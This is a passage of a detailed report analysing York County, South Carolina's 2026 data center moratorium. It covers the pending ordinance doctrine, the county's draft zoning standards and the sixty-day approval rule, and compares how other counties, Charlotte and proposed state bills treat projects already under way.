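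York County still uses code names. It planned to identify Octapharma at the second of three votes, when residents could comment at a public hearing. In October the council was considering incentives for two more companies, identified only as Project Pear and Project Utopia, according to WSOC-TV's *York County Council considers two major projects totaling $42.5 million* (2026).

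## Applications awaiting a decision, and the rules being written during the pause

On February 6, 2026, five months before the moratorium began, the York County council took a first vote on stricter standards for data centers and applied them to new plans immediately. An ordinance normally has no force until it passes third reading, but the council relied on the pending ordinance doctrine, a court rule that lets a local government apply a proposed zoning change to applications filed before the change is finally adopted. The county wants to improve these draft standards during the pause.

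### The Charleston billboard case

The doctrine comes from the South Carolina Supreme Court's *Sherman v. Reavis* (1979). In the summer of 1977, Charleston finished annexing an area known as the Neck. The annexation ended the county zoning that had banned billboards there, and the city had not yet replaced it. On August 12 the city advertised a public hearing and published a map of its proposed zoning. Five days later its planning and zoning commission recommended a plan that would ban billboards on land owned by Harold and Minnie Sherman.

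The Shermans applied for billboard permits on September 8, and the city refused. The council gave the new zoning its first reading on September 13 and adopted it on September 27. A lower court nevertheless ordered the city to issue the permits. The Shermans argued that no zoning rule prohibited billboards on the day they applied.

The Supreme Court reversed that order. If filing an application alone secured the old rules, anyone who heard about a proposed ordinance could defeat it by applying before the final vote. The Shermans had admitted in oral argument that they were trying to do this, and they had shown little or no spending on the project. The court contrasted them with owners in earlier cases who had spent money under an issued permit or relied in good faith on the zoning in force when they applied.

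Under the South Carolina Supreme Court's test, an ordinance is legally pending once the council "has resolved to consider a particular scheme of rezoning" and has advertised that it will hold public hearings. The proposal in *Continental Southeastern Group v. City of Folly Beach* (1986) failed this test. A residents' association had given the city two draft ordinances that would have limited building heights and ruled out a large condominium project. The city council voted against the rezoning and advertised no further hearing, but the city later cited the pending ordinance doctrine when it refused the developer a permit for an access road. The court upheld an order to issue the permit.

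York County's first reading met the first part of the test. The Tega Cay Sun reported that the council had scheduled a hearing for March 16 but did not say when the county advertised it. If the notice appeared a week or two after the vote, a company that filed a plan in between could argue that the old rules still applied.

A company could also point out that the Shermans' land had no zoning, whereas York County's industrial zoning allowed data centers by right. One that bought land and paid engineers on that basis before February would be more like the owners in the earlier cases than like the Shermans. The Folly Beach decision doesn't settle this, because although the land there was zoned, the developer won because the city had no pending ordinance, and the court did not limit the doctrine to newly annexed land.

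### What the draft requires

The council added several requirements at second reading on March 16, including the ban on groundwater wells. The main standards, as the Tega Cay Sun described them, are:

| Subject | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Approval | Special exception in the two main industrial districts; conditional use in Business and Technology districts |
| Distance from residential property lines | 200 feet for buildings, 300 feet for ground equipment |
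| Cooling | Closed-loop or similar low-water systems; no groundwater wells |
| Noise | Study by an acoustical engineer, with screens or enclosures for equipment |
| Vibration | None that people can detect at the property line without instruments |
| Generators | Emergencies and periodic testing only |
| Utilities | Disclosure of peak water and power demand, plus a letter from each provider confirming that it can and will serve the site |

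A closed-loop system reuses the same water, so it needs much less than a system that cools by evaporation. The draft also moves data centers into the same land-use category as factories, which means they need the widest planted buffer.

Jonathan Buono, the county's planning director, told WSOC-TV that the noise study would have to show that a site would comply "at full build out," so a developer could not pass by studying only the first building on a campus. The wording would also help address Stacy Armstrong's complaint that the QTS noise study covered chillers but no generators, if the final rule lists the equipment an engineer must include.

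The rules on appearance may conflict. Buono said light-colored materials help keep buildings cool by reflecting sunlight, but the Tega Cay Sun reported that the draft calls for non-reflective "earth tone" finishes to reduce glare. Darker walls would be less conspicuous to neighbors but would absorb more heat, and heat is one of the subjects the county now wants to study.

QTS objected mainly to the special exception, which would change who approves data centers and how. Its lawyer told the council on March 16 that the change would create "a subjective and frankly political process," but said QTS was willing to abide by the protections on noise, vibration and water.

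The lawyer had reason to call the process less predictable than by-right approval, in which a project that meets the written standards cannot be refused. But the Board of Zoning Appeals is separate from the council, and Hubbard notes that state law requires the board to put its findings of fact and legal conclusions in writing. A developer can challenge those findings in court.

The county could address much of the objection by making data centers a conditional use in the industrial districts too, so that staff would check each project against a list of conditions. But neighbors would lose their public hearing, and the same conditions may not suit every site. For example, the draft's setbacks run from residential property lines, so they do little for Steve Penland, whose farm borders the QTS campus.

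### A draft still waiting for its third vote

The March vote on second reading was probably split. The Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Moves Forward on Data Center Regulations and Infrastructure Projects* (2026) described it as unanimous, but the same outlet's report of a 5-2 vote is more credible because it names the two members who voted no.

Third reading does not appear to have taken place. On April 6 a council member suggested considering a moratorium when the draft went to the Planning and Zoning Committee. Council chair Christi Cox told residents on May 4 that the committee was still reviewing the draft, according to WRHI's *Council Defers Highway 160 Drive-Thru Rezoning, Rejects Baxter Golf Cart Ordinance* (2026). On May 26 interim county attorney Laura Dover described the ordinance as pending. WRHI's reports of the three moratorium votes do not mention a final vote on the standards.

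An opinion from the South Carolina Attorney General (1994) suggests that the draft can stay pending before the council indefinitely. State Representative Herbert Kirsh of Clover had asked about two proposed zoning ordinances, one of them for Lake Wylie. The Attorney General advised him that no state law sets a deadline for passing a county ordinance or requires a council to do anything to keep one pending. Bills in the General Assembly die when it adjourns for good, but a county council is a continuing body.

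The opinion addresses a different question, however, and does not discuss the Charleston case. An ordinance can remain available for a third vote without giving the county an unlimited right to enforce it in the meantime. The Charleston decision allowed a city to refuse a permit that conflicted with a "pending and later enacted" ordinance. In that case, 19 days passed between the Shermans' application and the final vote. If York County's draft were still pending on April 13, 2027, it would have been in use for more than fourteen months without becoming law.

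A court might accept that delay if the council adopted something close to the February draft. The delay would be harder to defend if the council abandoned the standards or replaced them with very different ones, because a developer could argue that the county had never been considering the "particular scheme" it enacted.

The council could reduce this risk by adopting the present draft during the pause and amending it when the studies are complete. The draft's gaps would harm few developers in the meantime, since the moratorium already blocks new approvals. Adopting the draft would also make it clear that the special exception requirement applied if the pause expired before the county had better rules.

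Adding the consultants' recommendations at third reading would be quicker, but major additions to the data center standards could go beyond the notice for the public hearing and force the council to advertise another one. On May 4 the council ruled out an amendment to extend a golf cart ordinance to the whole county because the change would have gone beyond that ordinance's hearing notice.

### What it means to hold an application

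The doctrine lets the county judge an application by the draft rules. The moratorium goes further and requires staff to hold pending applications without deciding them.

A held application can be worse for the owner than a refusal. A developer can appeal to the planning commission when staff reject a site plan, but a hold leaves no decision to appeal. The owner would probably have to ask a court for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring officials to perform a legal duty. The Shermans and the Folly Beach developer both sought one.

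Meanwhile, the owner keeps paying for the land and any loans. A purchase contract that depends on county approval might expire, much as Phelix Byrd lost his buyer in Hartsville. A pending application does not entitle the owner to the old rules, because a vested right in York County begins with approval of a site plan.

The county could face a similar dispute over applications filed between the first and third votes on the moratorium. Newberry County (2026) addressed that period by invoking the pending ordinance doctrine in the title of its own data center moratorium. York County's order to hold pending applications has much the same effect, but it would not undo an approval granted before July 13.

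It is unclear whether York County has held any applications. Hyslip reported the instruction to staff without naming a project, and WSOC-TV did not mention any held applications in its October report. QTS hoped to start building its second phase in early 2027, so it would be an obvious candidate if it had submitted plans for that phase by July 13. Neither QTS nor the county has publicly said that the company submitted them by then.

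### The sixty-day rule

Holding a site plan could conflict with section 6-29-1150 of the state code, under which a complete plan counts as approved if officials do not act on it within sixty days. The county must then issue a letter of approval and authorization to proceed.

Suppose a company submitted a complete site plan on June 22, 2026. The moratorium began 21 days later, and the sixty days ended on August 21. If staff had just kept the plan on file, the company could have demanded its letter of approval on August 22.

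The county would have a weak argument that the moratorium stopped the clock, because a county ordinance cannot override a state deadline and section 6-29-1150 has no exception for moratoria. The same section requires officials to record the grounds for approving or disapproving a plan, which suggests that to "act" on an application means to make one of those decisions, not to place it on hold, as the county might argue.

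The county's stronger argument would be that the plan was incomplete. Under the draft standards, an applicant needs a noise study and letters from utility providers. If the plan lacked them, the county could say that the sixty days never began. The company would answer that the deadline depends on documents required by the land development regulations, and that the draft was only a proposed change to the zoning code.

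Even if the company won, it might gain little. Under the draft standards, a data center plan filed after February 6 also needs a special exception. The sixty-day rule does not provide one because it covers development plans and subdivision plats, not requests to the Board of Zoning Appeals. Without the special exception, the company would have no vested right to build.

The hold should affect few older plans, only those that were incomplete or whose owners had agreed to more time. A complete plan filed just before the February cutoff would have reached its deadline in early April, and one filed by May 13 would have reached it before the moratorium began. An owner whose complete plan had already passed the deadline could claim that the county had no pending plan left to hold.

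Staff could avoid this dispute by asking each applicant to agree in writing to wait, which the rule allows. If an applicant refused, staff could reject the plan, citing the moratorium. The applicant could then appeal, but the plan would not be approved by default.

### Four subjects, with different limits

Of the four subjects for study, the county has more power over noise, generators and heat than over electricity rates.

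The noise study is supposed to go beyond what county ordinances measure. Ordinary noise readings usually give little weight to low frequencies, so a facility can meet a decibel limit and still produce a hum that bothers people indoors. An engineer could recommend a separate limit for low-frequency sound, or readings taken at night when other noise dies down. Armstrong told the council in April that county monitoring had missed the noise near her home, so the study would also need to examine how officials measure sound.

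The draft already limits generator use to emergencies and testing. A consultant could help define an emergency and recommend testing hours or a limit on how many generators run at once. York County can regulate these details through zoning if its aim is to reduce noise, but it may have less freedom to set pollution limits because the state issues air permits for generators.

Residents have made conflicting claims about heat. In April, Tammy Norett warned of a heat island, an area that stays warmer than its surroundings, and in May, Penland disputed statements about air temperatures. Measurements around operating data centers could show whether the effect reaches neighboring homes. If it does, the county could respond with larger setbacks, more trees or different cooling equipment, but the draft's 200-foot setback may already be enough if the effect fades within a short distance.

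Electricity rates are the hardest subject for the county. Penland told the council in May that electricity costs had risen 267% over five years where companies built data centers. Even if accurate, this figure does not show how much of the increase data centers caused, since fuel prices and other grid projects can also raise costs.

The county could not set household rates even if a consultant calculated the data centers' share. A state commission approves the rates of investor-owned utilities, and electric cooperatives like the one serving QTS generally set theirs through boards elected by their members. York County could use a study to argue its case to the commission or a cooperative's board. It could also keep the draft's requirement for a letter from the utility promising enough power, but that letter would not show who will pay for new equipment.

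The planning commission raised the question of the county's legal authority on June 30, according to Govly. Getting an answer before hiring experts would make sense, because the county could otherwise spend much of the pause studying rates instead of writing enforceable limits on noise and generators.

### Whether the work can finish by April

It is unclear whether the county invited bids for the study in October, as it had hoped, or has since hired anyone. A request for bids at the end of October would have left about five and a half months before the pause expires on April 13, 2027.

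That leaves little time, because consultants would have to prepare bids and the county would have to choose one and sign a contract before the research could start. Other South Carolina counties that have paused data centers may want the same experts. Buono told WSOC-TV in March that York County's standards would be a "jumping off point" for much of the state, so staff may find few local rules to copy.

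The county's recent rural zoning project, a rough comparison, took just under six months with a structured public process, according to the Tega Cay Sun. If a data center study began in early January and took as long, it would end in early July. Three votes on a new ordinance would take another four weeks if they kept the pace of the moratorium votes. The pause would then need to last until August, almost thirteen months after it began.

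The council could adopt some rules sooner by handling the subjects separately, starting with generator testing hours, which should take less research than electricity rates. It could also end the pause in April and rely on the pending draft while the studies continued, but a developer might then win approval before the county added the missing protections.

### Whom the new rules could bind

The studies' effect will depend partly on which law the county changes. Data center standards in the zoning code mainly govern projects that still need approval, while a general noise ordinance can apply to a building already operating.

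| Project | New data center zoning standards | General county noise ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Application filed after the pause | Apply | Applies |
| Application on hold | Apply, unless the owner proves that the plan already counts as approved | Applies |
| Unbuilt QTS building without a vested plan or a permit | Apply | Applies |
| Unbuilt QTS building with a vested plan | Do not apply while the right lasts | Probably applies as a health and safety law |
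| Finished building | Normally do not apply unless the owner expands it | Applies |

On May 4, a resident asked the council to require any new permit on an existing site to meet the draft standards. Cox replied that the county had approved QTS before the council took up the new rules. That reply is sound for any building on a current, approved site plan, but it does not settle the matter for the five later buildings, because nobody has publicly shown that such a plan covers them.

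The draft's starting date is also unclear. In February the Tega Cay Sun reported that the standards applied to new "permit applications," but in March it referred to new "development plans." The difference matters for a building that has an approved plan but no permit. If its plan has vested, the county cannot use the draft to require a larger setback when QTS applies for the permit.

Finished buildings normally stay under the rules in force when they were built, but state law does not guarantee this forever. According to the Attorney General's opinion, a county may let existing uses continue after a zoning change or set a date by which they must comply, and it can give owners enough time to recover their investment. That might work for a billboard, but a data center costing almost $900 million would need a very long period, and its owner would probably sue.

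A stricter general noise ordinance would be more practical. It would cover QTS's first buildings, its later ones, and other noisy industries. QTS could still object if the limit were so low that an approved building could not operate. The county would therefore need evidence that the limit protected residents' health and that available equipment could meet it.

Some questions about existing sites do not require a zoning study. Armstrong told the council in May that county records showed no water use by QTS, although the company held nine permits for unlimited water-tank fills. The permits cost $630 each, or about $5,670 a year in total. If the county's water department issues them, the county could start metering the water or change the price without waiting for the moratorium to end.

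## How other data center pauses treat projects already under way

York County's moratorium exempts projects with vested rights, but public accounts do not make clear whether a planned building on a partly built campus counts as a "new" data center. Other councils and legislators proposed or adopted pauses in 2026 that cover different projects. The wording matters most to companies partway through the process, such as one that has a site plan but still needs building permits.

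### Pending applications in South Carolina

The council in Chester County, just south of York County, first voted on a data center pause on June 15, the same evening as York County's first vote. South Carolina Public Radio's *Chester County Council approves first reading to pause future data center applications* (2026) described a six-month pause during which the council would study long-term effects on the community. The council adopted it unanimously on July 20. WSOC-TV's *Chester County approves 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reported that nobody can build a new data center in the county for at least six months, until January 20, 2027.

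Those two descriptions could lead to different results for a pending application. A company that applied in early July could argue that a pause on future applications did not cover its project, but a halt on all new data centers would still stop the project. A company with a vested site plan would be safer under either description, because the state's Vested Rights Act also binds Chester County.

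By early October, Clarendon County, southeast of Columbia, had adopted a six-month pause on new data centers and battery energy storage systems. Environmental advocates were grateful for the pause but wanted the county to close a loophole and be more transparent, according to The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon* (2026).

A data center with a vested plan could also continue in Clarendon County. But if the owner decided to add large batteries for backup power, the county might treat them as a separate project and refuse to approve them during its pause on batteries.

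Spartanburg County's one-year pause expressly covers pending applications, including all those the county has not finalized, according to Blythewood Online's report after the first vote. The council acted after a data center company applied for a land development permit on a site where a bitcoin mining facility had operated for several years. The site's history of similar use did not exempt the company's project from the pause.

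The county's $2.8 billion data center project can continue. NorthMark Strategies is converting a former Kohler kitchen and bath factory and plans to generate its own power there. State regulators first approved 24 natural gas generators of 2 megawatts each, or 48 megawatts in all. NorthMark has since asked to add eleven gas turbines, for a total of about 450 megawatts.

The county's pause does not stop the state from approving the turbines, so opponents turned to state agencies. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, asked the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, to halt construction until the commission made a final ruling. York County's pause likewise does not stop the state from issuing air permits for QTS's generators.

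Newberry County Council scheduled its final vote on a pause of up to twelve months for July 15. The text in its *County Council Agenda* (2026) bars the county from accepting data center applications or acting on any that have not received final approval. It also lists building permits that depend on an earlier zoning or land use approval. Reports of York County's ordinance do not mention such permits.

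Under that wording, the halt might block three buildings if a developer has an approved site plan for five but permits for only two. The ordinance has no exception for vested rights, although state law would still protect any building on a vested plan. The list is also tentative, because the halt "may apply" to the approvals on it.

Joanie Winters, Newberry County's attorney, told the council on June 17 that the pending ordinance doctrine treats an ordinance as if it had passed once it has its first reading. This simplified the doctrine, which in the Charleston billboard case also required the city to have advertised a public hearing. She said the pause would stop even conversations about building a data center, but the ordinance refers only to permits and applications. Residents had asked for a permanent ban, which Winters said the county could not impose without authority from the state.

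### A nine-building campus without approval

Colleton County, in the south of the state, had a proposal much like the QTS campus. Eagle Rock Partners, a Charlotte developer, wanted to build a 1,000-megawatt complex of nine large buildings on about 859 acres of timberland. But QTS already had two buildings under construction when York County acted, while Eagle Rock was still asking the Board of Zoning Appeals for a special exception.

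Eagle Rock's application relied on a recent zoning change that allowed data centers in rural areas by special exception. On January 9, 2026, residents Miles Crosby and Jennifer Singleton, represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center, sued to overturn that change. They argued that it violated state law, the county's comprehensive plan and its zoning code, according to the center's *Landowners sue Colleton County over data center ordinance* (2026).

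The site was in the ACE Basin, a largely undeveloped watershed around the Ashepoo, Combahee and Edisto rivers. DeWitt reported in *South Carolina county passes first reading on data center moratorium* (2026) that the property had more than 200 acres of wetlands and that the site plan suggested filling 1.5 acres of them.

On May 4 the council voted unanimously at first reading to pause data center approvals for six months. DeWitt reported that the vote put Eagle Rock's project on hold. The pause applied to every kind of land use approval and stopped the county from reviewing applications as well as granting them. York County's moratorium used very similar language a month later.

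The ordinance was not yet law, but without a special exception, Eagle Rock would have had trouble claiming a vested right, and the county could have cited the pending ordinance doctrine to apply the pause early.

The lawsuit also put Eagle Rock at risk, because striking down the zoning change would have removed the rule that let it apply. Residents near Lake Wylie have no obvious basis for a similar lawsuit, because QTS built on land where the county's industrial zoning already allowed data centers by right.

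Colleton County then changed where data centers could go. On September 4, the council gave second reading to three ordinances that the county said would allow growth while "remaining conservation oriented" (Colleton County, 2026). Later that month, it approved measures to allow data centers farther north, according to WTMA's *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north* (2026).

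In October, Colleton County settled with the Southern Environmental Law Center. The settlement would prohibit data centers across much of the ACE Basin, according to WTMA's *Colleton County settles lawsuit, creating exclusion zone for data centers* (2026). Mahoney's *Residents Stopped a Data Center* (2026) credited residents with defeating the project but reported that a gas plant still threatened the same Black community.

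A county may change its zoning during a pause, so a developer without approval can lose the ability to build as well as time. York County could block any QTS building without a vested plan by rezoning the land or adopting standards the building couldn't meet. However, it would face a stronger takings claim than Colleton County would have, because QTS already owns its land and has started building on it.

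### Charlotte's warning about projects in the pipeline

Charlotte's city council voted unanimously on June 8 to stop accepting applications for new data centers for 150 days. The city says developers can finish and operate any project it approved before that date, so a developer with approval did not need to have started construction. The moratorium also leaves in place any rezoning the city has already adopted.

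Some Charlotte council members wanted to freeze projects that already had permits. Councilwoman Victoria Watlington supported the moratorium but opposed freezing those projects, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026). In a video posted the day before the vote, she warned that stopping projects already under way could bring serious legal consequences at taxpayers' expense.

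Watlington acknowledged the objection that people who expect a project to cause harm see no reason to wait for the harm to happen. But she wanted the city to use the 150 days to gather evidence on whether very large data centers posed an imminent threat to public health and safety.

Chatham County, in central North Carolina, was already facing a lawsuit of the kind she described. The county adopted a twelve-month pause on February 11. ECO TIP West, a land development company, had planned a 750-megawatt data center on land zoned for heavy industry since 2018. In October 2025 the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the company could build the data center by right once public water and sewer service was available.

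North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the company said those services were in place and that it had spent more than $11 million. The county refused to exempt the project and stopped processing its site plan. ECO TIP asked the court to declare the pause invalid, confirm its vested rights and award damages. County officials had not filed a formal response when the newspaper reported the suit in May.

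ECO TIP's situation resembles that of QTS's five later buildings, if those buildings have no approved site plan. Both companies had industrial land and plans that relied on by-right zoning. ECO TIP also has a county permit confirming that it can use its land for a data center, and nobody has publicly produced a similar document for QTS's later buildings. Such a permit would probably not create a vested right in York County, where that right begins with site plan approval.

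Developers can also sue without any approval. RCM Hill had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for a data center project in Hill County, Texas, when the county imposed a moratorium. The company sued in federal court on May 27, seeking $100 million in a takings-based claim, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). By June 5, the county had rescinded the moratorium, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

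RCM Hill argued that the Texas county had exceeded its powers, and Texas counties usually cannot block development. York County has zoning authority under state law, so a developer with only a contract to buy land would have a weaker case against it. But the Texas suit shows that a pause can still carry legal risk when it exempts approved projects.

Charlotte's pause was due to end on November 5, but on October 26 the council extended it until October 18, 2027, at the latest. The pause could last 497 days in total, more than three times its original length.

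The city had planned to study data centers for the first 75 days and write any changes to its code in the next 75. By October it had a report on the effects of data centers from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and a task force was preparing recommendations. But the city still wanted more time to work with experts and hire a consultant to help write the rules. York County was only hoping to invite bids for its study that month, so its April deadline looks optimistic.

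### When an existing data center wants to grow

A pause on "new" data centers can leave owners unsure whether they may add to existing ones. The nine-month moratorium that Durham County, North Carolina, adopted on August 24 bars new data centers and expansions of existing ones beyond 100,000 total square feet.

In *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*, Jones (2026) explained that commissioners had considered banning all data centers but worried about holding back companies that needed small ones. Jones, the deputy county manager, estimated that Durham County had 15 to 20 data centers, most serving a single company or nearby users. Very large facilities typically cover at least 200,000 square feet, which would exceed the limit.

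An owner with a 60,000-square-foot data center could add up to 40,000 square feet under this rule, while a data center already at 100,000 square feet could not expand. The rule limits floor area but not power or noise, so an owner could fit more powerful computers and cooling equipment into the same building, which might affect neighbors more than a modest addition would.

Anne Arundel County, Maryland, by contrast, exempts expansions of existing facilities from its 15-month moratorium, which the county council passed unanimously in September, according to Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*. The county's 109,455-square-foot Sandy Farms Data Center can therefore expand during the pause, although it would be too large to do so under Durham County's rule.

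The exemption protects owners who chose a site with room to expand, but it could also allow a large addition next to homes while the county is still writing its standards. Durham County's limit avoids that problem, but it is stricter on a small addition to a large data center than on a much larger addition to a small one.

Anderson County, South Carolina, chose a stricter rule. Its moratorium prevents both new data centers and expansions of existing ones, Wilson reported in *Council Oks Data Center Moratorium, Tax Incentives for 2 New Industries*.

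The *Data Center Moratorium* of Gates County, in northeastern North Carolina, sets out a similar one-year halt in more detail. It covers applications to alter or expand a data center, including building permits. It exempts interior renovations that neither increase computing capacity nor affect the building's outside appearance or noise, so an owner could still repair offices.

None of these rules fits QTS's campus neatly. In spring 2026 QTS had no finished or operating data center there, so an exemption like Anne Arundel County's might not treat the later buildings as expansions. QTS would have to argue that a campus under construction counted as an existing facility. A limit like Durham County's would avoid much of that argument, because a large building would exceed it whether the county considered it new or an addition.

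### The statewide resolution

The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5286* (2026) could have stopped more of the QTS campus than the county moratorium. The bill would have banned final approvals for a "new data center" until January 1, 2028. Its non-exhaustive list of approvals included rezonings, special exceptions, site plans, building permits, fee-in-lieu-of-taxes agreements and other incentives.

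H. 5286 defined a data center as a facility that mainly stores, manages and processes digital data. The definition listed the equipment inside, including power and cooling systems with a capacity of at least one megawatt, but the resolution did not define "new."

For a half-built campus, the result would have depended on whether each building counted as a separate facility. If so, every unbuilt building would have been a new data center, and the county could not have issued a building permit for it until 2028. If the whole campus counted as one facility, QTS could have argued that the campus was no longer new and that all nine buildings could proceed.

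The definition partly supports both readings. Each QTS building will need its own computers and cooling, but the definition also includes substations, which can serve several buildings. Officials might instead have asked whether the county had approved the campus before the resolution took effect. In that case, the same planning records would have been important under H. 5286 as under York County's moratorium.

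Even buildings under construction might have been at some risk. If an official had considered a certificate of occupancy a final approval, QTS could have completed a building but been unable to open it. A court would probably have avoided that result by ruling that a building under construction was not new.

Vested rights would also have been less secure under H. 5286, because the General Assembly can change the Vested Rights Act or make an exception to it. The bill did not mention the Act, so QTS could have argued that "new" excluded buildings on a vested plan. If that argument failed, QTS might have been left with only a claim for money. The ban would have lasted more than eight months beyond the April 2027 end of York County's moratorium.

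H. 5286 was more lenient than York County's moratorium in one way, because it prohibited only final approval, while the moratorium also stops the county from considering applications. Under H. 5286, officials could still have accepted site plans and held hearings so that projects were ready for approval on January 1, 2028.

The ban on incentives would not have canceled the tax agreement that QTS received in 2023. It could have stopped the county from granting a new agreement for the land QTS bought later, or possibly from giving QTS more time to finish the campus under the 2023 agreement. Such a ban could seriously hinder a company that needs a tax agreement. In Spartanburg County, TigerDC withdrew its proposed $3 billion data center in February shortly before the council voted down its two tax agreements, according to Spartan Weekly's *Legislative bills, moratorium filed for regulating data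 centers* (2026).

The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 5526* (2026) would have stopped governments from accepting data center applications or acting on anything "which has not received final approval." The halt had no fixed end date and would have lasted until the General Assembly created a statewide approval process. It would have applied to facilities with a peak demand of at least five megawatts.

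The resolution defined a data center to include a "campus of facilities," so QTS's nine buildings could have counted as one project. Under the most natural reading, the resolution would still have frozen any building permit the county had not yet issued. QTS could have argued that "final approval" referred to the whole campus, but it would have needed to show that the county had approved all nine buildings.

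Newberry County's ordinance repeats much of this language, including the reference to a campus, so the statewide proposal seems to have influenced the county's pause even though the proposal never became law.

Neither resolution got beyond committee. Representative Steven Long, who filed H. 5286, had said there was too little time in the session to write a proper set of rules. The last recorded action on H. 5286 was on March 5, when one representative asked to withdraw as a sponsor. The South Carolina General Assembly sent the other resolution to the same committee on April 14.

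Two Senate proposals for statewide rules never reached a floor vote either. Senator Tom Davis's proposal would have set standards for location, water, power costs and noise, with a state office to handle permits. All of these measures were from the 2025-2026 session, so supporters would need to introduce new ones in 2027. Nobody appears to have filed a new bill for a statewide pause by early December 2026.

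On September 23, Governor Henry McMaster declined to call for a statewide moratorium (Schechter, 2026, *Gov. McMaster declines calling for SC-wide data center moratorium*). On July 23, he had joined 22 other governors in signing a voluntary pledge that data centers should pay their own power costs (AARP, *What Gov. McMaster's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill*). The pledge addresses a problem York County has little power to solve, but it does not stop construction or create enforceable limits on rates.

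Counties continued to act on their own. Thirteen of the state's 46 counties enacted moratoriums between January and October 2, six of them in September, according to *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (O'Toole, 2026). At least two more were considering a pause. In July, Orangeburg County's council took up a proposal much like H. 5286, which would have stopped site plans, building permits, and applications for tax incentives, according to BTW Media's *Orangeburg County weighs data centre moratorium*.

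### The pauses compared

In the table, "protected if vested" reflects state law, not necessarily the wording of the local ordinance. "Unclear" means the reported terms are not enough to determine how the pause treats projects already under way.

| Place | Length | Approved projects | Pending applications | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York County, SC | Nine months | Exempt if vested | On hold | Unclear |
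| Chester County, SC | Six months | Protected if vested | Unclear | Unclear |
| Clarendon County, SC | Six months | Protected if vested | Unclear | Unclear |
| Colleton County, SC (as proposed) | Six months | Protected if vested | On hold | On hold if they need a new approval |
| Spartanburg County, SC (as proposed) | One year | NorthMark project continues | On hold unless finalized | Unclear |
| Newberry County, SC (as proposed) | Up to one year | Protected if vested | On hold without final approval | On hold if they need a new approval |
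| Charlotte, NC | 150 days, then extended to October 18, 2027, at the latest | May continue | On hold unless state law exempts them | Unclear |
| Durham County, NC | Nine months | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed up to 100,000 total square feet |
| Anne Arundel County, MD | 15 months | Unclear | Unclear | Exempt |
| South Carolina, H. 5286 (not enacted) | Until January 1, 2028 | Later permits blocked if the data center is "new" | Officials could process them but not give final approval | Depends on the meaning of "new" |
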